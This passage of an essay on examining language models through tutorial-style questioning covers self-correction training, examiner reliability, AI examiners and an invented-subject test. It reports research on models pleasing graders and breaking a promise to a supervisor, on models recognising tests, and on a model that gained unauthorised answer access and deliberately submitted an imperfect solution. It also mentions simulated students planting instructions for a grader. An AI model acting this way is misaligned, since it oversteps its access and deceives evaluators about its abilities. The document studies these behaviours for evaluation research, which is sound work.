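The table also shows that both models gave up more right answers after training than before. This seems to be due to an extra component, a second model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate's answers after the conversation, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. Without this component, the trained 9B model corrected 15.2% of its wrong answers and gave up only 3.6% of its right ones, both better than the untrained model's figures. Adding the component raised both percentages. A tutor would not normally let a second student choose between the first student's answers, so the results without the component are the fairer guide to what the training achieved.

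In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked how many distinct carbon signals a cube-shaped molecule produces in a certain kind of spectrum when acid groups are attached at two corners diagonally across one face. The model first answered three. When asked only to verify its reasoning, it reworked the symmetry, separated the cube's carbons into four kinds, added the carbon of the acid groups and got five, which is right. An examiner could test whether it had really used the symmetry by moving the groups. The right answer is four for neighbouring corners and three for opposite corners of the whole cube, which may be where the model's first answer came from.

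Detecting errors is part of understanding, so format training that teaches a model to find its own mistakes is useful and does not obviously spoil the test. But it does change what a tutorial score means. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max answered 58.4% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, almost 12 points more than the trained 9B model. After criticism, the gap was less than 3 points. An examiner who marked only the final answers would think the two models nearly equal, but a user who relied on first answers would get more wrong ones from the 9B model.

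The scoring rule also gives a higher score for recovering from a mistake (1) than for being right twice (0.6). A model that could answer correctly at first would therefore score higher by giving a wrong answer and correcting it after the critic spoke. Xu, Zhou and colleagues apply the training mainly to the second answer, which removes most of this incentive, and their models' first answers show no clear sign of deliberate mistakes. Scoring whole conversations this way might train a model to make mistakes on purpose and then correct them. This could mislead tutors, who are impressed when a student finds and repairs the flaw in an argument.

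Imitation alone gave poorer results. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on good answers to single questions, stronger training produced more corrections but also more surrenders, and in the strongest version surrenders outnumbered corrections. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a right final answer did little better than no training, because the extra corrections and surrenders nearly cancelled out. None of these models had memorised the test, so the experiment does not show whether a memoriser could learn the same skill or would only appear to have it.

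### Learning what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards the model's output. The model can earn that reward by doing the task, or by working out what the grader scores highly and producing that. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell which one the model is doing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, describing a world in which the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set described how a model should behave. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.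 If R is the rate at which a model writes in style f, the basic measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

A positive result means the model follows the grader, and a negative result means it follows the users. The paper mostly uses a version of this measure based on odds, which accounts for how little a habit already close to 0% or 100% can change.

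To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each had learnt to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at several points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the strength of the trend varied by test. Conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, showed little or no such trend.

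The largest effect was on honesty. In one task, the model can finish the work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewards finished work and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they stated the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The effect of what the grader supposedly rewarded therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

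Models trained in this way may not all become eager to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or on the kind and amount of training.

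Pleasing the grader is also different from cheating. Alexander Meinke, who co-wrote the paper, met so much confusion about this that he wrote a short note on it in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026). His example is a model that could rig a program to pass its tests but writes it properly because it reasons that the grader would probably notice the rigging. The model does the right thing for the wrong reason, but a tutor has little reason to mind, since many students learn mechanics only to please an examiner and can still solve problems about pulleys.

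Problems arise when a model can satisfy the grader with something other than a correct answer. If the grader checks that the bath never fills, the model has to get that right, but if marks are given for thoughtful qualifications, it can earn them by adding qualifications. Højmark and colleagues studied code and promises, not explanations, so they did not test whether o3 would fake understanding. But their results make it harder to assume that a model which answers a tutor well is simply trying to solve the problem.

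### Why varied practice may not help

Training models on a wider variety of tasks, a natural remedy for narrow tricks, may encourage broader ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

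The post *Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple model to reach a similar hypothesis. In this toy model, reasoning about the reward starts out rare, and training on varied tasks makes it more common. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed for it to prevail, but enough variety always makes up for a low starting point. Real training could behave differently.

To apply this idea to tutorials, suppose a developer runs 10 practice tutorials in each of 1,000 subjects. Learning how rates combine will help the model in the 10 tutorials about taps and perhaps in a few others. Learning to restate the question, add a qualification and concede a point gracefully will help it in all 10,000, if the grader rewards these habits. The model therefore gets about a thousand times as much practice in these habits as in solving problems about taps.

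But general reasoning is also useful in every subject. A habit of checking extreme cases would help with the drain, the melting ice and many legal arguments. Variety by itself therefore gives an empty manner no advantage over real ability. It favours whatever the grader rewards in every subject, and a grader who can recognise wrong answers in all of them would encourage the habit of checking.

### Knowing that it is an examination

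Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, even when nobody has told them. Højmark and colleagues avoided telling a model what its grader wanted, partly because a capable model might suspect a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. Their paper includes three transcripts of this happening. In one, the model writes that it should side with users because graders will reward that. In another, the model treats a stated grader preference as a trap. In the third, GPT-5.5 treats the contrast between grader and users as a test and writes its code the way the users want. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often models recognise a test.

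The paper also collects evidence from developers. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

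That last case makes hesitation poor evidence that a model is working something out. Tutors often treat a small stumble as a sign of real thought, with reason, because a student who recites rarely hesitates in the right places. But a model that knows what examiners find suspicious could stumble on purpose. The Mythos model was submitting a solution rather than answering a tutor, and a single case doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

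A tutorial is presumably also one of the easier tests for a model to recognise, because few people who want to know how long a bath will take to fill would ask why the rates add, then introduce a drain, and then claim to have another student's answer.

A model that recognises the test may try harder. This does little to weaken a high score as evidence that the model can solve the problem, because effort does not supply a missing ability. But the score may be a very poor guide to what the model will do for an ordinary user. The model may check its arithmetic in the tutorial but not when somebody casually asks how long a bath will take to fill. A low score can also mislead if the model has some reason to appear weaker than it is.

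### The coached applicant

Admissions tutors have long dealt with coached applicants. Some schools run practice interviews, and a coached applicant may have a stock of remarks for difficult moments, such as "that's interesting, let me think about the limiting case", and may say this before having any idea what the limiting case is. Experienced interviewers respond by asking about something the coach did not cover, which would be sensible with a model too. But coaching a model is more effective than coaching a person.

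A model can practise far more than any applicant, and under better-controlled conditions. ReCrit compares several of a model's attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A coach cannot do this with a student, because the student remembers the first attempt while making the second.

A coach also has to start afresh with every student, whereas a developer trains one model and copies it, so all the copies have had the same coaching. An interviewer who sees 20 applicants will probably meet some who have had no coaching, and can learn from them what an honest struggle with the question looks like, but an examiner who opens 20 conversations with one model meets the same coached candidate each time. If the transcript of any of those conversations is used in later training, every copy of the next version may know the questions.

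Training differs from coaching mainly in that it can work directly on the score. A coach has to guess what interviewers like, and hears only months later whether the applicant got in. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, including behaviour that neither the developer nor the grader has noticed. Small changes in the scoring can visibly change what the model does. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues introduced the penalty of 0.1 for remaining wrong, the share of questions on which the model corrected itself rose from 3.5% to 5.1%. When they increased the penalty to 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers. If a grader slightly preferred confident or long answers, training would presumably produce more of them.

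A student also has less to gain than a language model from sounding fluent without understanding. Talking fluently about a subject one does not understand is tiring, and most people cannot keep it up for an hour of examination. Fluent answers take a language model no extra computation, so it can keep giving them for as long as the examiner keeps asking questions.

### What a pass is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much format training could matter. Suppose that 100 models understand a problem and another 100 have memorised the answer, and that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second would pass a tutorial. The models that pass will include 90 that understand the problem and 10 that have memorised the answer, so a pass raises the probability that a model understands from 50% to 90%.

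Now suppose that format training allows 60% of the memorisers to pass and does not change the pass rate of the models that understand. The 150 passes then include 90 models that understand and 60 that do not, so a pass raises the probability of understanding to only 60%. The tutorial reads as well as before, but passing it is now very weak evidence that a model understands.

In general, the odds after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by

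(pass rate of those who understand) / (pass rate of those who have memorised)

This ratio is 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. An examiner often does not know whether a model has had format training. If the examiner thinks both cases are equally likely, the memorisers' expected pass rate is the average of 10% and 60%, or 35%. The table shows the probability that a model that has passed understands the problem.

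| Probability before the tutorial | No format training | Unknown | Format training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 39% | 27% |
| 50% | 90% | 72% | 60% |
| 80% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

Training a model on the questioning weakens the test most when the examiner has most reason to doubt that the model understands. The top row might describe a model whose training data is known to contain the test. A pass made understanding more likely than not before the model was trained on the questioning, but no longer does. In the bottom row, the examiner already believed the model understood, so a pass added little even before that training.

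Failing is still useful evidence of memorisation after format training. Starting from even odds, a model that fails without format training has a 10% chance of understanding the problem. With format training, 10 of the models that understand and 40 of the memorisers fail, so the chance is 20%. Format training weakens a pass as evidence of understanding far more than it weakens a failure as evidence of memorisation.

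Repeated tutorials are unlikely to be independent trials. If they were, six passes would multiply the odds by 1.5^6, or about 11, which is slightly better than one pass without format training. But if 60% of the memorisers have learnt the manner so well that they always pass and the rest always fail, and the models that understand are equally consistent, passes after the first add no evidence. More tutorials help only if they contain the kinds of questions that the coached memorisers cannot answer, which in practice means new problems with answers that somebody can check.

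### An experiment that could supply the missing number

Everything in this calculation depends on the 60%, which researchers could measure. The core of the experiment would be four models: with and without memorised answers, and with and without format training. It would also need models that had learnt the subject, to make sure that examiners were still passing the candidates who deserved it. It could run like this:

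1. Choose a subject with problems that the starting model cannot solve. Set some of them aside, so that no model meets them in training.
2. Leave one version of the model as it is, train another on the answers to the remaining problems, and teach a third the subject through lessons and worked examples.
3. Make two copies of each version. Give one copy format training on tutorials in unrelated subjects, such as contract law or medieval history, so that it can learn the manner of a good answer but none of the physics. Train the other copy on an equal amount of ordinary conversation about law and history.
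4. Have examiners who do not know which model is which give all six the same kind of tutorial, and decide whether each understands.
5. Give all six a written test on the problems set aside, with a program to check the answers.

If format training spoils the tutorial, the results should look roughly like this:

| What the model learnt | Original questions | Tutorial, without format training | Tutorial, with format training | Fresh problems |
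|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Fail | Fail | Fail, or a few passes | Fail |
| The answers | Pass | Fail | Many passes | Fail |
| The subject | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The result to look for is a model in the middle row that convinces the examiners but then cannot solve a fresh problem. If the model that learnt only the format also passed many tutorials, the examiners would be judging only manner, and a candidate could pass without knowing the answers. If format training also raised scores on the fresh problems, it would have taught a real skill, such as checking one's work, and the extra passes would be at least partly deserved.

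Each model would need a few hundred tutorials. With 200, a model with a true pass rate of 60% would typically score within about 3 or 4 points of that, which is easily enough to distinguish it from one at 10%. Training also involves chance, so the researchers should build each of the six models more than once. They could also train another copy on tutorials about the memorised problems, then compare its replies to follow-ups from those tutorials with its replies to new follow-ups. The difference would show how much it gained from knowing the questions, beyond what it gained from learning how to respond in a tutorial.

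Each existing experiment covers part of this design. Yu and colleagues compared models with and without memorised answers, and separately trained one on a two-turn test, but did not combine the two. Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained models to handle criticism but did not plant any answers. Højmark and colleagues measured how much models aimed to please a grader, but not whether they understood their work. None of them tested a model that had both memorised the answers and had long practice at discussing them. A commercial chatbot may well be closer to that than to any model in these experiments.

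## Who asks the questions, and how the examination is built

Any test of understanding by conversation needs examiners who can tell a sound answer from one that is merely well delivered, and who would agree with each other about the same candidate. Medical colleges have studied for decades how often human examiners meet this standard. More recently, universities have begun using language models to examine students, and researchers have used them to examine other models.

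### How far human examiners agree

Doctors who want to join the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the UK take a clinical examination called PACES, in which they see patients and answer questions at five stations. Two examiners watch the same performance at each station and mark it without conferring, so any difference between their marks comes from the examiners. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, used 142,030 of these marks to estimate how strict each of 1,259 examiners was. Of the variation they could explain, 87% came from differences between candidates, 12% from the strictness of examiners and 1% from the difficulty of the stations.

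They then recalculated the results as if every examiner had been equally strict. Of the 10,145 candidates, 2.6% would have passed instead of failing and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing, so about one result in 25 would have changed. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* attributes this small effect partly to each candidate having met ten examiners. A single examiner can have a much larger effect. McManus and colleagues cite a 1974 study in which candidates who met a certain "Examiner X" had a pass rate of 46.3%, compared with 66.0% for everyone else.

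The European diploma in anaesthesiology is closer to a tutorial, because candidates only talk. Each candidate sits four 25-minute vivas and meets eight examiners. Sciberras, Klimek and colleagues (2024) studied 325 examiners and 2,905 candidates in *Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*. They found a standard deviation of 0.42 for examiners' leniency and 1.13 for candidates' ability, and attributed about 26% of the variation to examiners. That percentage seems to compare the standard deviations without squaring them. Squaring them gives about 12%, the same as in PACES. Examiners' strictness mattered far more in a communication skills test cited in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, where it explained 44% of the variation in scores and students' ability explained only 10.3%.

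Examiners become more consistent when they all ask set questions and use a marking scheme. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* (Abuzied and Nabag, 2023) reviewed 24 studies of such structured vivas. Few measured reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an examination ranks candidates consistently. One found 0.80 for a structured viva and 0.50 for a traditional one, and another found 0.7 to 0.8 compared with 0.3 to 0.4.

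According to *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, an oral exam needs 6 to 10 cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80. The standard formula for the reliability of n similar cases is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one case. Solving for r gives a single case a reliability of only about 0.3 to 0.4. An hour with one tutor on one problem is probably closer to one case than to ten.

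### Covering a subject or finding a limit

A structured viva mostly checks coverage. The anaesthetists answer 20 questions spread over their subject, and their total score estimates how much of it they know. Tutors more often look for the point at which a candidate's understanding fails, and they can find it very quickly. Suppose 15 questions run from easiest to hardest, and the candidate can answer all of them up to some point and none beyond it. An examiner who starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time will find that point with four questions.

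Mikhelson (2026), in *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests*, describes an automated examination built around this search. The examiner raises the difficulty until the student struggles, and then offers help in four steps: a nudge to think again, a cue that points to the missing idea, a narrow question about the exact point of failure and, if all these fail, the missing fact itself. The mark for an answer is

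(discount for the help given) × (value of the answer)

The discount might multiply the mark by 1 for no help, 0.8 after one hint and 0 once the examiner has supplied the fact. The examination also caps the marks for each topic and level, so a student cannot make up for failing the hard questions by answering dozens of easy ones. Mikhelson gives the theory and a simulated transcript, but no results from students.

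Searching for a limit works only if a candidate who can answer the hard questions can also answer the easier ones. This is roughly true of students, but GPT-5.2's answers to the physics inventory showed that a model can answer hard questions and still miss easier ones. An examiner of models should therefore first ask questions across the whole subject, including easy ones, and then ask more questions close to those the model got wrong.

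### Language models that examine students

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a course at New York University's Stern School of Business in which a talking AI examiner gave the final examination. The examiner questioned 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026, first about their own projects and then about a case from the course. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 separately marked each transcript on five criteria. Each model then read the other two models' marks and reasons and marked the transcript again.

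In the first group of students, all three models gave the same mark on 29% of the criteria before this exchange and 74% after it. In the second group, the figures were 49% and 86%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models changed their marks because of evidence the others cited from the transcripts, but they cannot rule out that the marks simply moved closer together. Agreement reached after such an exchange is weaker evidence than agreement between examiners who have not conferred. In the first group, Gemini's marks started more than three points out of 20 above Claude's and were still about a point higher after the exchange.

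The course's instructor and teaching assistant marked the first 36 examinations themselves. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, which were the most lenient, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter marks after reading the evidence for them. This check was informal, and a blind comparison with experts would be much more informative.

In the first group, 31% of the examiner's questioning turns contained two or more questions. A program that caught these and requested a single question cut the figure to 11%. When students asked the examiner to repeat a question, it often reworded it and so changed what it was asking. Tutors would find these two faults familiar, but not the examiner's inability to choose at random. Told to pick one of eight cases at random, it picked the same case in 6 of 7 examinations. After Ipeirotis and Rizakos removed that case, it picked another in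 14 of 22. They now use ordinary code to make the choice. Anyone who wants the statistical guarantees of random questions should do the same, because a student (or a developer) could easily prepare for an examiner that picks some cases much more often than others.

In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) came closer to the tutor's habit of asking about prepared work. In 546 sittings, they examined 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel on programs the students had submitted. Students could use AI to write the programs. An AI examiner read each program and asked three typed questions about particular lines. It could also ask how the program would behave under different conditions, for instance if the code were changed. The next question was harder after a good answer and easier after a poor one. A second model marked the code without seeing the examination, and a third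 marked the examination without direct access to the code.

On the exercise chosen for the main analysis, students' oral scores had almost no correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07), but a moderate one with their average grades across the degree (0.42). We would expect this if good code no longer shows that a student understands it but questioning still does. However, average grades also reflect how well a student writes under time pressure, and nobody compared the AI's marks with a human examiner's. Some of the marks look generous. One student wrongly claimed that a loop in their own script would keep running past the command that stops it, and still scored 69 out of 100.

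### The Korvath Procedure

An examiner that knows the answers may accidentally reveal them. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) tried to prevent this by dividing the work between two models. The interviewer talks to the student without access to the reference answers or marking scheme. A hidden evaluator, which has both, updates the student's marks after each reply and sends the interviewer a short instruction, such as to ask for more detail or move to the next topic.

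Students get less credit the more help they need from the interviewer. In a question about the Turing test, a student who volunteers that it involves an interrogator, a person and a machine gets full credit for that point. If the interviewer first has to ask who takes part, the student gets partial credit. A student who only repeats what the interviewer has said gets none.

Challen and Zilles tested the system on 11 simulated students. GPT-4o played each one, with instructions about what the student knew and how to behave. Five were honest students of differing ability. The other six knew nothing and tried to get a good grade anyway, for example by coaxing answers out of the interviewer, confidently inventing facts or planting instructions for the grader.

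At first, simulated students who were supposed to know nothing about the Turing test gave answers that drew on the model's training data. Challen and Zilles therefore invented a subject, the Korvath Procedure, described as a method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself. They gave it an inventor, a paper dated 2011 and a full set of components and measurements. Because the procedure could not have been in any model's training data, each simulated student had only the information about it in its instructions.

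All 11 received the intended grades, and the conversations passed all 619 automated checks, such as whether the interviewer had revealed any reference material. But Challen and Zilles had revised the system, including its prompts, until it produced these results, so they do not show how often it would grade a new student correctly. The checks are still useful for noticing when a later change breaks something.

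Tests with real students showed that the evaluator marked too leniently, a fault that simulated students had not revealed. Eleven people on a small course made 41 attempts, of which the evaluator graded 40 and gave 20 the top grade. When another model marked the finished transcripts, it gave the top grade to only 2. The original model was also stricter when it read whole transcripts, so the leniency seems to have come from marking turn by turn. Human marking was not a reliable standard either, since Challen and Zilles themselves agreed on only 6 of the 10 transcripts they both marked.

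They traced the fault by adding a simulated student who knows everything but gives only one fact in answer to each question. This student should have received the second grade at best, but received the top one. The evaluator had put terms from the reference answers into its instructions to the interviewer, the interviewer had passed them on to the student, and the evaluator had then credited the student with them.

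Invented subjects also work well for examining models, because a model cannot have memorised an answer about something that did not exist when it was trained. This advantage is temporary. The Korvath Procedure's name and outline are now public, so the next generation of models may well have been trained on them.

### Language models as candidates

In VivaBench, the model being examined asks most of the questions. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) bases VivaBench on the oral examinations of medical students. The model reads a few facts about a patient, asks about symptoms and physical signs, and gives a provisional diagnosis. It then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. Chiu and colleagues report 1,762 clinical cases in their online summary, but in the paper they report 990 that physicians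 had reviewed and kept.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of six models from 2025. Its first choice of final diagnosis was right in 35% of cases when it had to gather the information by interview, and in 69% when it received everything at once. The other five scored 16% to 32% with the interview and 47% to 63% with full information. When Chiu and colleagues had a model sort the failures by cause, the two largest groups were poor initial hypotheses (348 cases) and settling on a diagnosis too soon (291).

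VivaBench tests whether a model asks for the facts it needs, which most tutorials do not. It shows little about memorisation, because all the reviewed cases come from published reports, and Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on them. A model that had memorised a report would recognise it more easily from the full details than from the opening lines, so memory could account for part of the gap between 35% and 69%. A better test of memorisation would alter one finding so that a different diagnosis became correct, then check whether the model still gave the published one.

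In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), models question one another in a tournament. In each round, one model writes a question, an answer and a way of checking it. Three other models act as judges, and all three must accept the question before the opponent sees it. The questioner can see how the opponent did in earlier rounds and target its weaknesses. Ten models played 3,600 rounds.

Models that answered well did not always write good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, the highest rate of any model. Some rejected questions came with working that contradicted the supplied answer. GPT-5.5 was best in both roles, with 98.6% of its answers correct and 9.7% of its questions rejected.

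Models were more likely to fail in subjects where they had failed before. Chen and colleagues used the first half of the games to find subjects in which a model had failed a particular opponent's questions, and the second half to test it again. It failed 31.4% of that opponent's new questions in those subjects, compared with 7.1% in subjects where it had not failed before. With questions from a different opponent, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%. Some of this difference is because weaker models fail more often at everything and because logic is harder than history. The subjects were also as broad as "natural science", so the results point to general weaknesses rather than particular misunderstandings.

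LivingArena's questions are new, so a model is unlikely to have memorised one word for word. But the questioner may have adapted an old puzzle that was also in the answerer's training data, and a correct answer could still come from a memorised template. The questioner chooses the next question, as a tutor would, but the answerer sees each question on its own and never has to defend an earlier answer.

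### Hints, fluency and ignorance

Human examiners give answers away too. In *Stakeholder perspectives on the Emirati board comprehensive clinical examination*, assessors who observed a medical board examination in the United Arab Emirates described some examiners' comments as "sometimes leading". A tutor who asks "Wouldn't the open drain slow things down?" tells the student which way the answer changes. The order of questions can also be a hint. In Sarne and colleagues' examination, a student who knows the rule for choosing questions and receives a harder one can infer that the last answer was good. Hiding the answers from the interviewer helps only if its instructions don't contain them either. Challen and Zilles now plan to have a model read each finished transcript and give credit only for what the student introduced.

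Graders may also reward fluency. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* explains that medical examiners are prone to a halo effect, in which a candidate's communication skills raise their marks for everything else. Model graders have similar weaknesses. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that they can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. Yu and colleagues' grader agreed closely with human raters, but this agreement is not very reassuring if people and models both give high marks to the same fluent but wrong answers.

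Mikhelson's examiner would be especially likely to give high marks to a well-structured but false answer. During the conversation it marks the structure of an answer, such as whether the student connects several facts or only lists them, and an instructor checks the content later. A model trained on the format could score well by connecting false facts. Examination designers can measure how much style affects the marks by giving the grader each answer in plain and polished wording and comparing the scores.

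The remaining difficulty is that an examiner who knows less than the candidate can miss a false step or reject a correct answer that looks unfamiliar. In Sarne and colleagues' course, the model that marked the code failed to identify a fault as coming from a file supplied by the staff, and took points from 148 of 216 students for it. The LivingArena judges have a similar problem, since no experts have checked their decisions. If enough of them share a mistaken belief, a model that answers correctly will lose the point.

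An examiner can still test a stronger candidate by asking questions whose answers are easier to check than to find. Victoria's questions about the shuffled networks were like this, and Lean makes long proofs easy to check. For an everyday subject, the examiner can often write a short program that computes the correct answer for each changed case.

### Going back to the same point

An examiner who has asked a model a leading question can go back to a copy of the conversation saved just before it and ask something else, which a tutor cannot do with a student. The examiner can also make many copies and continue each one differently. After a model has answered "12 minutes" to the problem of the two taps, the examiner might ask about the open drain in one copy, ask about the drying shirts in another, and raise a false objection in a third. Separate copies are useful because, in a single conversation,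 the drain question might prompt the model to use rates and so affect its answer about the shirts.

The examiner can also edit the record so that the model appears to have answered "25 minutes", and then ask whether it is sure. This lets the examiner use the same problem to test whether a model keeps a right answer and whether it corrects a wrong one. The model may behave a little differently after words it would not have produced, so examiners should also include some mistakes the model made itself.

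Repeating the whole examination is also cheap. Challen and Zilles's median conversation cost $0.27, so 100 conversations would cost about as much as an hour or two of a teaching assistant's time. Repeating the same questions measures only how consistent a model is, so the examiner should also use new ones. Chiu and colleagues ran each model through VivaBench only once. Chen and colleagues had each pair of models play four times, with new questions, but did not try different follow-ups from the same saved conversation. Examiners who try this should switch off any feature that carries memories between conversations, and check that the developer has not changed the model during the testing.

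A tutor has other advantages. Over a term, the tutor reads a student's work every week, knows which books the student was supposed to read, and will notice an essay that sounds like somebody else. One of the models that marked Challen and Zilles's transcripts flagged a "marked register shift" between a student's casual messages and polished answers, but it had only one conversation as evidence. A tutor can also return in the sixth week to a mistake from the second and find out whether the correction lasted. A fresh conversation with a model normally carries nothing over from the last one, so there is no correction to test. But familiarity can also give tutors false confidence, as it did the German biology tutors.

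The tutor's greatest advantage is probably knowing roughly what the student has been taught. An examiner of AI models can regain most of this advantage by inventing the subject being tested.

### A worked examination on an invented subject

The following examination tests whether a model can understand rules it has just read or can only imitate a solved example. It cannot show where the model's answer about taps or melting ice came from, which would take changed cases about taps or ice. The subject is torrel, a material that does not exist. The examiner gives the model three rules:

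1. Each flash of light adds charge to a piece of torrel, and the charge never leaks away.
2. When the charge reaches 10 units or more, the piece rings and its charge returns to zero.
3. The piece ignores the first flash after each ring.

The model also receives a solved example, in which a fresh piece given 12 flashes of 3 units each rings twice, at flashes 4 and 9.

The examiner begins by asking how to find the number of rings for any number of 3-unit flashes. A model might answer that you divide the number of flashes by five and round down, because the two rings are five flashes apart. This works for 12 flashes. The examiner makes no comment and asks about 14. The piece rings at flashes 4, 9 and 14, so the correct answer is three, but the model's method gives two. If the model instead answers that the first ring takes four flashes and each later one takes five, the examiner might ask next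 about the new rule in the last row below. Every model gets all six questions so that the scores are comparable, but the order depends on its answers.

| Question | Correct answer | Likely answer from a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| How many rings do 14 flashes of 3 units produce? | 3 | 2, from dividing by five |
| How many do 12 flashes of 5 units produce? | 4 | 2, copied from the example |
| How many do 12 flashes of 3 units produce if they are an hour apart? | 2, because the charge does not leak | Some other number, because the other changes mattered |
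| Could stronger flashes produce seven rings from 12 flashes? | No. The piece ignores the flash after each ring, so six is the most possible | Yes, if they are strong enough |
| Another student carries over any charge above 10 after a ring, and gets three rings in the solved example. What went wrong? | The charge returns to zero, so nothing carries over | Agreement, or a complaint about a different step |
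| Suppose the piece now ignores one flash after its first ring, two after its second, and so on. How many rings do 20 flashes of 3 units produce? | 3, at flashes 4, 9 and 15 | 4, from the old rule |

The last question is there partly because torrel is not entirely new. Simple models of a nerve cell also build up charge, fire and then briefly stop responding, and a language model will have been trained on descriptions of them. Knowing about nerve cells helps much less once the number of ignored flashes grows with every ring.

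Each question carries two marks, one for the answer and one for a reason that leads to it. A short program that simulates torrel checks the numbers. To limit the halo effect, the grader sees one reason at a time and looks for particular facts, such as the ignored flash in the question about seven rings. The marks halve if the model needs a general prompt like "go through it again", and fall to zero if the examiner has to name the rule the model missed. To pass, the model needs at least 10 of the 12 marks, including all four for the question about seven rings and the question with the new rule, so that easy calculations cannot make up for a failure on either.

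Suppose a model earns full marks on the first three questions and finds the other student's mistake, for 8 marks. It answers that strong flashes could produce seven rings, but corrects itself with a sound reason after a general prompt, and earns 1. It answers "four" to the last question and explains the old rule perfectly, which earns nothing. It fails with a total of 9. The examiner also knows what to test next, because the model can follow the rules it was given but may not be able to stop using one.

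The examiner then tests how the model responds to a challenge, using 100 copies of the conversation saved after the question about 14 flashes. In 50 of them, the examiner keeps the model's correct answer of three and objects that the piece would ignore flash 14. This objection is false because the last ring was at flash 9. In the other 50, the examiner changes the recorded answer to two and correctly objects that the piece has been charging since flash 11. If the model corrects 45 of the wrong answers (90%) and gives up 10 of the right ones (20%), it scores 70 points (90 − 20).

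Finally, the examiner repeats the examination in 20 versions, each with a new name for the material, new numbers and a different change to the rules. A model that passes all 20 probably has less than a 14% chance of failing the next. The pass mark of 10 is a guess until somebody tries the examination on two kinds of model. A model trained to recite the six answers should fail the new versions, and one that has learnt to solve such problems should pass.
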